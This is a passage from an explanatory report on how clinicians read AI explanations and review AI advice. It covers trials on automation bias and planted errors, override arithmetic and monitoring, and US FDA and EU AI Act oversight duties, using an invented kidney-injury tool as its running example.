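Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from admission notes. The first was free text in which GPT-4 gave the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome. The second and third coloured words in the notes, one using LIME to identify the words that influenced the prediction and the other using the model's own attention weights. The fourth showed similar patients.

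Fifteen clinicians preferred free text, 12 preferred LIME, and none preferred attention weights. Twenty-one complained that the attention weights highlighted irrelevant words, including "of" and "with". Eighteen agreed that free text increased their confidence, and 12 agreed that LIME did.

The attention weights came directly from the predictive model, while the free text came from a different model that had read the note and the prediction. Clinicians preferred the more plausible version, whether or not it was faithful. (Attention weights are themselves an uncertain guide to what drives a prediction.)

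Hou and Wang's survey is good evidence that nurses want readable reasons. It can't show whether those reasons would help a nurse reject a wrong prediction, because Hou and Wang removed examples with obvious mistakes before the survey and asked for opinions instead of testing decisions.

Other studies suggest that clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for such a test. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment rated all three formats about equally helpful, despite the differences in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with AI without explanations. According to Xu and colleagues, the same study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

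Preference still matters, because clinicians may not read a format they dislike. It makes sense to use their opinions to discard unreadable formats, then test the rest with planted errors.

### Whether a specialist would write a safer text

Machines produced all the explanations in both 2026 experiments, so neither shows whether explanations written by a specialist would have been safer. A specialist might mention a reason for doubt that GPT-4V's instructions excluded. But a specialist given only the wrong label might defend it just as well.

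Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, describes a randomised comparison in which people correctly identified skin conditions 7.9% of the time with a web search, 22.8% with AI predictions, and 36.2% with an interface that used panels of dermatologists in place of the AI. This compares the quality of the diagnoses people received, so it does not show who would write the better explanation of the same diagnosis.

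A fair trial for the kidney tool would vary only who writes the explanations. A kidney physician and an LLM would each explain the same estimates and attributions, some with planted errors, at similar length and with the same information. Each surgeon would read only one author's explanations, without knowing who wrote them.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose surgeons followed 30% of the wrong estimates with one author's text and 20% with the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions about wrong estimates in each group would have to be about

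$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.3\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.8]}{(0.3-0.2)^2}\approx 290$$

If each surgeon saw six wrong estimates, that would take 49 surgeons per group, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same surgeon tend to be similar. The step-by-step group in Spitzer and colleagues' study made fewer than a third as many decisions about wrong advice.

### Matching the explanation to the reader

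| Reader and task | Reasonable choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced clinician reading a risk estimate | The number, the average and a few short reasons | Weak: LLM text showed no accuracy benefit for physicians |
| Specialist using an LLM to diagnose a hard case | One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | Moderate for accuracy, little for catching errors |
| Trainee, or a clinician outside their own field | Reasons for and against, after a first decision | Indirect: LLM text misled lay people most |
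| Specialist checking the model or its text | The full attributions, with the text beside them | The comparison is impossible without them |

A surgeon using the kidney tool fits the first row when working on a familiar ward, and perhaps the third on their first night in a new hospital. The short template text would suit both situations because it includes a reason that lowered the estimate as well as the ones that raised it.

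The hospital could also add a warning about when to distrust the estimate, such as "If these blood tests were routine, the estimate is probably too high." The surgeon then wouldn't have to work out how the new ward routine affects the estimate. Specialists could write such a warning for any feature whose record lists a weakness. Neither 2026 experiment tested this kind of warning, so the hospital should include one in its own trial.

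It should run that trial with its current LLM. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V and Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, both from early 2024 and now far behind the best models. A newer LLM may point out that a label doesn't fit the image, if its instructions allow it, but it may also defend a wrong label more convincingly.

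## Arranging clinician review and testing that it works

Better wording doesn't reliably help clinicians catch wrong advice, so a hospital also has to arrange the conditions in which they read it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on philosophy, law, psychology and computer science to work out what those conditions are. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if four things are true. Each one becomes a fairly concrete question on the ward that uses the invented kidney tool:

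| Condition | Meaning | Question for the invented ward |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what happens | If the surgeon rejects the advice to stop vancomycin, does the patient still get the drug? |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation | Can the surgeon find out that the model counts overnight blood tests, and that the ward now orders them for everyone? |
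| Self-control | The person can pay attention, decide and follow through | Does the surgeon read the alert at a desk, or in the fourteenth hour of a shift? |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Does rejecting wrong advice cost the surgeon anything? |

People lack causal power when they have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options". For example, if the pharmacy software stops vancomycin as soon as the alert appears, a "reject" button that only records the surgeon's disagreement is a pseudo-option.

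The last condition can fail even when everyone means well. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's rating leads to a possibly needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Sterz and colleagues similarly warn that people who must file a report after every override may let bad advice stand. A hospital could ask for a one-line reason for both accepting and rejecting an alert, so that neither choice is easier.

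Tedium also weakens oversight, because few people can concentrate on a job in which almost nothing happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with advice for interface designers. Its premise is that people who find the work satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

### The case against relying on review

Some critics think rules requiring human review do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice. It also found that the policies are still reassuring, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

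Green describes a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose the system.

A hospital could do the same with the kidney tool by installing the model without recalibrating it, pointing out that a surgeon reviews every alert, and then blaming the surgeon when an antibiotic is wrongly stopped. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a surgeon who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent the error isn't morally responsible for it. People in that position seem to feel this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had a meaningful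 choice, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in JAMA, that vigilance is an unreliable safeguard because people are prone to error, so the system's design has to support it. More accurate AI may make this problem worse. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, notes that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs and miss the few errors it makes.

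Both arguments have good replies. Much of Green's evidence comes from police officers, judges and lay people, who often get little feedback. A judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released, whereas a surgeon can repeat a creatinine test the next day. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Dermatology physicians using CORA nearly always kept their correct answers when they saw that its sources didn't support its wrong one, so review can work when the reviewer has something to check.

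The vigilance argument is strongest when clinicians must watch for anything that might be wrong, and weaker when they have a specific question to answer, such as whether the patient is still taking vancomycin. According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor W. Nicholson Price II similarly wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles in the short term, with training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he would have regulators evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work without constant oversight.

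Green also wants to keep people involved. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human review. A hospital could meet the second requirement for the kidney tool by running a trial with planted errors.

### Judgement before or after the advice

Everett and colleagues tested whether clinicians should see an LLM's opinion before or after forming their own. Seventy US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they gave possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. Other physicians scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written them.

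The LLM was a version of GPT-4 instructed to produce its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, and summarize where the two agreed and disagreed. Twenty-seven physicians could use it from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the LLM and revised or kept those answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
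| LLM's opinion second | 82% |
| LLM's opinion first | 85% |
| LLM alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both groups scored higher than the physicians with ordinary references. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, the physicians who saw the LLM's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1 to 16). This fits the older research in which early suggestions helped physicians more than late ones, though Xu and colleagues found that order had almost no effect on accuracy. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the LLM was usually right, so seeing its opinion early was more likely to help than harm.

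The 75% is the average of the first answers from physicians who saw the LLM's opinion second, not the score of a separate group, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from thinking about the case twice. After they saw the opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The other group saw the LLM's opinion from the start and had no earlier scores to compare, so nobody can count how often their scores fell.

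Asking the physician first unexpectedly led the LLM to copy the physician's answers, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the LLM's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the prompt contained the physician's answers, but only 3% when it didn't. A physician with the wrong diagnosis could therefore see it repeated and take that as confirmation. Software can prevent this by sending the LLM only the case, then adding the physician's answers after the LLM has produced its own list.

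Answering alone before seeing the estimate added about a minute per case (688 seconds against 631), a difference that could be chance. For a surgeon with four kidney alerts a day, that would be only about four extra minutes. It would be reasonable to ask for a first judgement in a random share of cases, as a measurement, and show the estimate immediately in the rest.

### Showing how far to trust the advice

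After their first trial of planted errors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026). Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations when they wished. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial's registration required participants to have at least ten hours of training with LLMs.

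The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two nudges, small additions meant to steer attention without forbidding anything. The first stated ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The second showed a rating of the recommendation in each case, as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of those given by three LLMs from different families.

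Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. That would be a large effect for something a hospital could add to a screen. The result is the best evidence so far that a design change can help physicians cope with wrong advice.

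The trial tested the two nudges together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely, because telling a physician that ChatGPT is right in most cases doesn't help them find the three where it is wrong, and might even increase their trust in those three answers.

A bigger doubt is whether the light would work on errors that an LLM makes on its own. The researchers had altered the recommendations to make them wrong, and other LLMs have a good chance of detecting an altered answer. When a strong LLM makes its own mistake on a difficult case, three similar LLMs may make the same mistake and turn the light green. The physician would then be more confident in the wrong answer than with no light. The next trial should use errors that the LLM made on its own.

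Three LLMs would also be of little use for rating a 30% kidney estimate, because they can't recalculate it. A better light for the invented tool would compare current inputs with past ones and turn amber if, for example, the ward's average overnight blood-test count doubled within a week. This needs only a few lines of code and would catch the fault most likely to affect every patient at once.

Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, another way to show uncertainty. Instead of one answer, the model gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system can proceed alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

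### Time, second readers and specialists

Clinicians need time to review text even when a machine has written it, as with LLM drafts of doctors' replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

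These results don't show how often errors reach patients, but they suggest a bad incentive, because the surest way to save time with a draft is to send it unread. If the kidney tool produces 40 alerts a day and each needs three minutes of review, the surgeons need two hours a day between them, and the hospital should schedule that time.

A second reader can catch what the first one misses, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two clinicians catches 40% of the wrong estimates. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch

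$$1-(1-0.4)^2=0.64$$

or 64%. If the same misleading sentence fools them both, the figure is closer to 40%. The second reader should therefore look at the chart before reading the explanation text or the first reader's verdict.

The roles can also be reversed, with a clinician making the decision and an LLM acting as second reader. Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, does this with a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, describes it as a safety net that runs in the background at key points in the visit, such as the diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she says she would have missed "on any other day".

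*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of AI Consult in which 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the officers to use the tool. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which officers had the tool found that those with it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate.

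But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −0.4 to +0.8 percentage points, and would be somewhat wider after allowing for patients who saw the same officer, so the data are still compatible with a reduction in failures of nearly a fifth. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician writes, so it may take a very large trial to show that better decisions improve outcomes.

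The trial is the best evidence on clinicians using an LLM with real patients. It supports showing clinicians the LLM's opinion after they form their own, at least for the quality of their decisions, although no group saw the LLM's opinion first.

Clinicians also need someone to call when they disagree with the tool, but a convincing tool may make them less likely to call. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, doctors diagnosed 20 wrist injuries with or without AI support. Those with support asked for a CT scan in 14% of cases, compared with 28% for those without. They consulted a senior doctor in 11% of cases, compared with 21%, though that difference could be due to chance. Their diagnoses were at least as accurate, so the extra consultations may have been unnecessary, but if the tool had been wrong, a senior doctor might have caught the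 error.

The kidney alert could give the nephrologist's phone number and a rule for when to call, such as whenever the surgeon's own estimate differs from the tool's by a factor of three or more.

### When overrides make decisions worse

All of these arrangements assume that clinicians improve the result when they step in. Suppose the invented hospital turns its kidney estimates into recommendations to continue or stop a drug, and specialists later judge 1,000 of them. They find that 50 were wrong. Clinicians overrode 40 recommendations, but only 10 of those were among the wrong ones:

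| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Review caught only 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%, and three-quarters of the overrides rejected good advice. A manager who saw only the 4% override rate and the 5% error rate would probably think review was working, because the two are close. With only two options per decision, clinicians ended up right in 920 + 10 = 930 cases, compared with 950 without review.

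Counting cases treats all errors as equal. Review was still worthwhile if the average harm from the 10 corrected errors would have been more than three times that from the 30 new ones. That could easily be true if the corrected errors would have left serious infections untreated and the new ones led only to a day of unnecessary caution.

Green notes that some guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight, but an override rate makes a poor target. In the invented example, clinicians could raise theirs to 9% by rejecting another 50 correct recommendations.

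This problem grows as models improve. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft published a study of the system in *Science* in October 2026. Park (2026), in a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, writes that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and internet searches and 22% for physicians without references. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

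One of the physicians with references could review MAI-DxO's answers to the difficult cases and substitute their own diagnosis whenever the two differed. If the physician's errors were unrelated to the system's, the physician would correct a wrong answer in 0.36 × 0.17 = 6% of cases and replace a right answer with a wrong one in 0.64 × 0.83 = 53%, almost nine times as often.

Simulated cases can test how well a doctor or a machine gathers information and reasons from it. MAI-DxO's test of this was more realistic than Everett and colleagues' written cases, which supplied all the findings in advance. But the test can't show whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Published cases also have known and usually rare diagnoses, while many patients on a ward have common conditions. The physicians in the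 test were generalists working alone, and Sizov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should provide better evidence about ordinary practice.

The study compared the system with physicians working alone, so it doesn't measure how well physicians perform when they use the system. Other research has measured this, with mixed results. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment in which an AI was more accurate than most of 227 radiologists, yet seeing its output didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they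 were unsure.

In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote treatment strategies. On a 100-point scale of how fully each strategy met experts' requirements, physicians averaged 53 alone and 66 with an AI system's help. The system's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it was helping. Strategies earn points for mentioning the right considerations, which an LLM does consistently, so the gap in judgement may be smaller.

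*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends comparing physicians who use AI with physicians who don't, rather than comparing AI with physicians. This makes sense for deciding whether to buy a tool, but it doesn't test what the reviewer adds. A hospital that claims its review adds safety also needs to compare AI with a physician to AI alone.

The surgeon may still have good reason to override a kidney estimate. The calculation about MAI-DxO assumed that the doctor and the AI had the same information, and on a ward they often don't. The surgeon may have information the model lacks, such as that a blood sample was faulty or that the patient would refuse dialysis. But a surgeon who overrides the estimate because 30% "feels high" is replacing it with a guess that is probably worse.

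The surgeon should therefore have a narrower task than re-estimating the risk. The screen could prompt the surgeon to check whether the listed inputs are right, whether anything important is missing, and whether the suggested action suits this patient. Some faults, such as the effect of the new blood-test routine, can't be seen at the bedside, so somebody would have to monitor the ward's totals to notice them.

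### Finding out what review catches

To fill in the four cells of the invented table, the hospital needs a record of every output. For the kidney tool, the log should hold:

- the estimate, the input values and the attributions
- the exact explanation text, with the versions of the model, the template and any LLM prompt
- who opened the alert, when, and for how long
- what that person did next, with the reason for any override

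Without the exact text, nobody can later tell whether a surgeon overrode the estimate or a badly worded sentence about it.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined logs from 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI's draft replies to patients. Better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which added to the reading for no benefit. Like an override rate, a usage log doesn't show whether the drafts that people used were right.

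For that, the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong. Specialists can judge a random sample afterwards, but if 5% of recommendations are wrong, they must read 1,000 to find about 50. Planting test cases is quicker. Airports do this with baggage scanners, whose software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and identifies them as fake once the screener has responded. The kidney tool could occasionally show a surgeon a fictional patient with a wrong estimate. Test patients must never appear on the same screen as live orders, and the surgeons should know that tests happen, but not when.

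If surgeons catch 6 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. That interval is too wide to compare two wards, but it is enough to rule out that review catches most errors. The planted cases can also serve as training if surgeons are told the answers straight away. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later.

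### Monitoring a language model across its tasks

If an LLM words the kidney tool's text, the hospital probably also uses it for other tasks, such as writing discharge summaries. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring LLMs by capability instead of by task. A conventional model learns one task from one population, and its accuracy falls as the patients change, so it makes sense to monitor each model separately. An LLM uses the same general abilities, such as summarising or translating, in many tasks, so a weakness in one ability can affect every task that relies on it.

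Kellogg and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, write consultation notes and prepare discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each type of document. The omissions seem random until someone pools the reports and sees that they occur when the input is too long. Shortening the input then fixes the problem in all three.

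Pooling reports across tasks makes a shared problem easier to detect. Suppose, hypothetically, that three tasks each normally produce five reports of missing information a month, and one month each produces nine. For a single task, chance alone would produce nine or more reports in about 7% of months, so nobody would investigate. For the three tasks together, which normally produce 15 reports, chance alone would produce 27 or more in about 0.3% of months.

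Checking everything by hand isn't feasible, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest using automatic measures and LLM judges to screen the outputs and having people review the flagged ones. People also have to check the judges from time to time. Kellogg and colleagues don't report a trial of this proposal. Some of their suggested measures, such as how often clinicians accept or edit a text, have the same weakness as the override rate.

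Pooling can also hide a fault specific to one task. If an LLM reverses the direction of a SHAP value, the error will appear only in the kidney text. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses still need their own monitoring, and the kidney estimate comes from a conventional model that needs separate monitoring in any case. The hospital would monitor that model's calibration on each ward, and monitor the wording of the LLM's kidney text together with the LLM's other writing.

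### Keeping the ability to disagree

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years may lose the skill needed to review it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced a system that highlights suspicious growths and others afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

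The fall probably happened because doctors who had grown used to the highlights searched less well without them. But the study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured a visual skill over a few months, and the effect on a surgeon's judgement about kidneys could be smaller or slower to appear.

Skill loss weakens review because clinicians who do worse on their own know the right answer less often, which makes it harder for them to reject wrong advice from the AI. It also matters when the tool is down and they have to work without it.

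The hospital can check whether surgeons are becoming less accurate without the tool by asking each of them to judge 20 past cases unaided twice a year. Twenty cases are too few to assess one surgeon, but 30 surgeons would make 600 decisions in each round, enough to detect a fall in average accuracy from 80% to 70%. The first round should take place before the tool is introduced, to provide a baseline for later scores.

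## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

Regulators also consider clinician review, but in different ways. In the US, software that lets a clinician check the basis of its advice may avoid regulation as a medical device. In the EU, the makers and users of most AI medical devices will have a legal duty to make human oversight possible. Neither system determines who pays when an incorrect statement harms a patient. That depends mainly on negligence and product liability law.

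### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the US legal definition of a medical device. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the agency, explain the law's four criteria. Software stays outside the definition only if it meets all of them:

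1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
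4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software meets Criterion 3 if it offers a list of options, but not if it gives one specific answer, such as a single diagnosis. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA uses "enforcement discretion", which means the software is still legally a device but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This gives a developer less security than falling outside the legal definition of a device, because the FDA can change its policy without a new law.

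*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, concludes that the new guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The FDA's examples support that view. In one of them, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician is still a device. Duke's Sepsis Watch fits that description.

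### What the clinician has to be able to review

Criterion 4 matters most for explanation text. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, includes the FDA's detailed recommendations. The invented kidney tool could follow them like this:

| What the FDA recommends providing | Invented kidney tool |
|---|---|
| The purpose, intended users and intended patients | Estimates the risk of acute kidney injury within 72 hours, for surgeons treating adult inpatients |
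| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | Four features, with the rule for counting overnight blood tests |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results | Which hospitals supplied the past records, and how well the estimates matched outcomes |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Creatinine rose from 80 to 98 µmol/L, and nobody measured the vancomycin level |

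Facts about the individual patient belong in the software's output, but the rest can go in the labelling (the documents that accompany the product). The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the facts most relevant to the decision first. A short explanation with a link to a longer document would fit this advice.

In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and clinicians have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. The FDA still considers it a device because clinicians can't see exactly which inputs it uses, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

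An LLM could easily fill the last of these gaps with false information, as Zhu and colleagues' LLM did when its prompt left out the attributions. The FDA sets no test of faithfulness and suggests usability testing only "in some cases". But a clinician who reads a false reason can't review the real one, so a developer would have trouble arguing that such text meets Criterion 4.

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It reasons that automation bias grows in emergencies because clinicians have no time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails Criterion 4, no matter how good its labelling is.

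Urgency used to count under Criterion 3 as well. The National Law Review reported that the FDA's 6 January 2026 guidance removed most of the language about urgency but left one reference, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted it when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. This changes little for urgent tools because they still fail Criterion 4.

The rule on urgency is sensible, but having plenty of time doesn't guarantee a useful review. In Qazi, Ali and colleagues' first trial, the trained physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

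### How small changes turn software into a regulated device

The FDA's paired examples show how one product can move in and out of regulation:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | Change that brings FDA oversight | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis, for a clinician to revise and finalise | Analyses the image itself | 1 |
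| The same summary | Bases the diagnosis on sources that nobody can verify | 2 |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4 |
| Assigns patients with chronic back pain to a care pathway | Does the same for back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment | 4 |

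The hypothetical kidney tool predicts an injury within 72 hours. That falls between the examples, and the FDA does not specify how many hours make a decision time-critical. The FDA could reasonably treat the tool as urgent because it sends an alert and the surgeon might have to change an antibiotic the same day. The agency already classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as a device, partly because the agency considers the decisions time-critical. But a surgeon who sees a 72-hour estimate on the morning round usually has time to read the chart and repeat the creatinine test.

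The tool's inputs add to the uncertainty because repeated measurements can count as a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern fails Criterion 1. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses a series of readings over 24 hours of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. But it also says that software can interpret a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that normally includes creatinine, and suggest intravenous fluids without being a device. Comparing two creatinine values taken a day apart looks more like the metabolic panel example.

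The overnight blood-test count is harder to defend. Under Criterion 2, well-understood and accepted sources should support the relevance of each piece of information to the patient's care. Doctors accept that creatinine is relevant to the kidneys, but few textbooks would support the relevance of the number of tests staff ordered overnight. Including the count could therefore make the model a device, and the count is also the feature most likely to mislead the model.

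The developer would be wise to plan for device regulation, or at least to ask the FDA before launch. Dropping the blood-test count and replacing the alert with a daily list would strengthen the case for exemption but would not guarantee it.

### When an LLM rewords another device's result

A hospital might have an authorised program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and want an LLM to reword the program's report for the referring doctor. The FDA's examples don't cover this arrangement, but its account of Criterion 2 partly addresses it. The FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information if the software uses them in line with the device's FDA-required labelling. It gives the example of a summary stating that "twelve CAD annotations are present", where CAD means computer-aided detection. An LLM that reworded this as "The software marked 12 areas" would probably be handling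 medical information, not analysing an image.

The position would change if the LLM wrote "The software found 12 probable cancers". The program only marks areas for a radiologist to examine, so its labelling doesn't support using the results this way. The LLM would also be interpreting what the image means for the patient, which risks failing Criterion 1, and offering a specific diagnosis.

The criteria concern what the software is for, so one stray sentence wouldn't necessarily make the LLM a device. A prompt asking it to tell doctors what the marks probably are could make it one, even with the same LLM and input. The hospital should put the original device's labelled purpose in the prompt, forbid claims beyond it, and check the finished text for such claims.

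If the LLM is part of a product that is already a device, as the kidney tool may be, the developer has to validate the LLM's text too. Replacing the LLM might then require a new submission to the FDA.

### American rules on disclosure

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers electronic health records, where many of these tools run. The 2024 rule, from the federal office for health information technology, required companies seeking certification for their record systems to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's purpose, inputs, training data and results on tests for accuracy and fairness. The requirement took effect in January 2025. In December 2025, the office proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement to reduce the burden on developers.

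A hospital shouldn't depend on the rule for this information. It can require the same facts in its purchase contracts, including those for tools from companies other than the record system's supplier. But the facts describe a model in general, so they wouldn't show that the explanation for a particular patient was false.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to say so and explain how to reach a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover the kidney alert, which goes to a surgeon, but it would cover an LLM-written letter telling the patient about the estimate.

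The exemption makes sense if the provider reviews the message carefully, because the message is then in effect the provider's own. But the law sets no standard for the review. A provider who skims a draft and sends it can omit the notice, so the patient isn't told that a machine wrote the message and has little protection against the machine's mistakes. The hospital could keep the notice anyway, or at least record how long the provider had the draft open and what they changed.

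### Europe's duties for developers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. It calls the developer a provider and the hospital a deployer. The European Commission publishes the current wording of the three most relevant provisions as *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Output that the hospital can interpret and use properly, with instructions covering accuracy, limitations, input data, oversight and logs |
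| 14 | Developer | A design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it |
| 26 | Hospital | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; use according to the instructions; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months |

Together these requirements cover most of what makes oversight meaningful. Time isn't listed, although "necessary support" could include it. A bigger gap is that overseers must be able to reject wrong output, but nobody has to show that they do. A hospital could assign trained surgeons with full authority to review the kidney alerts and appear to comply, even if the surgeons caught only 20% of the errors.

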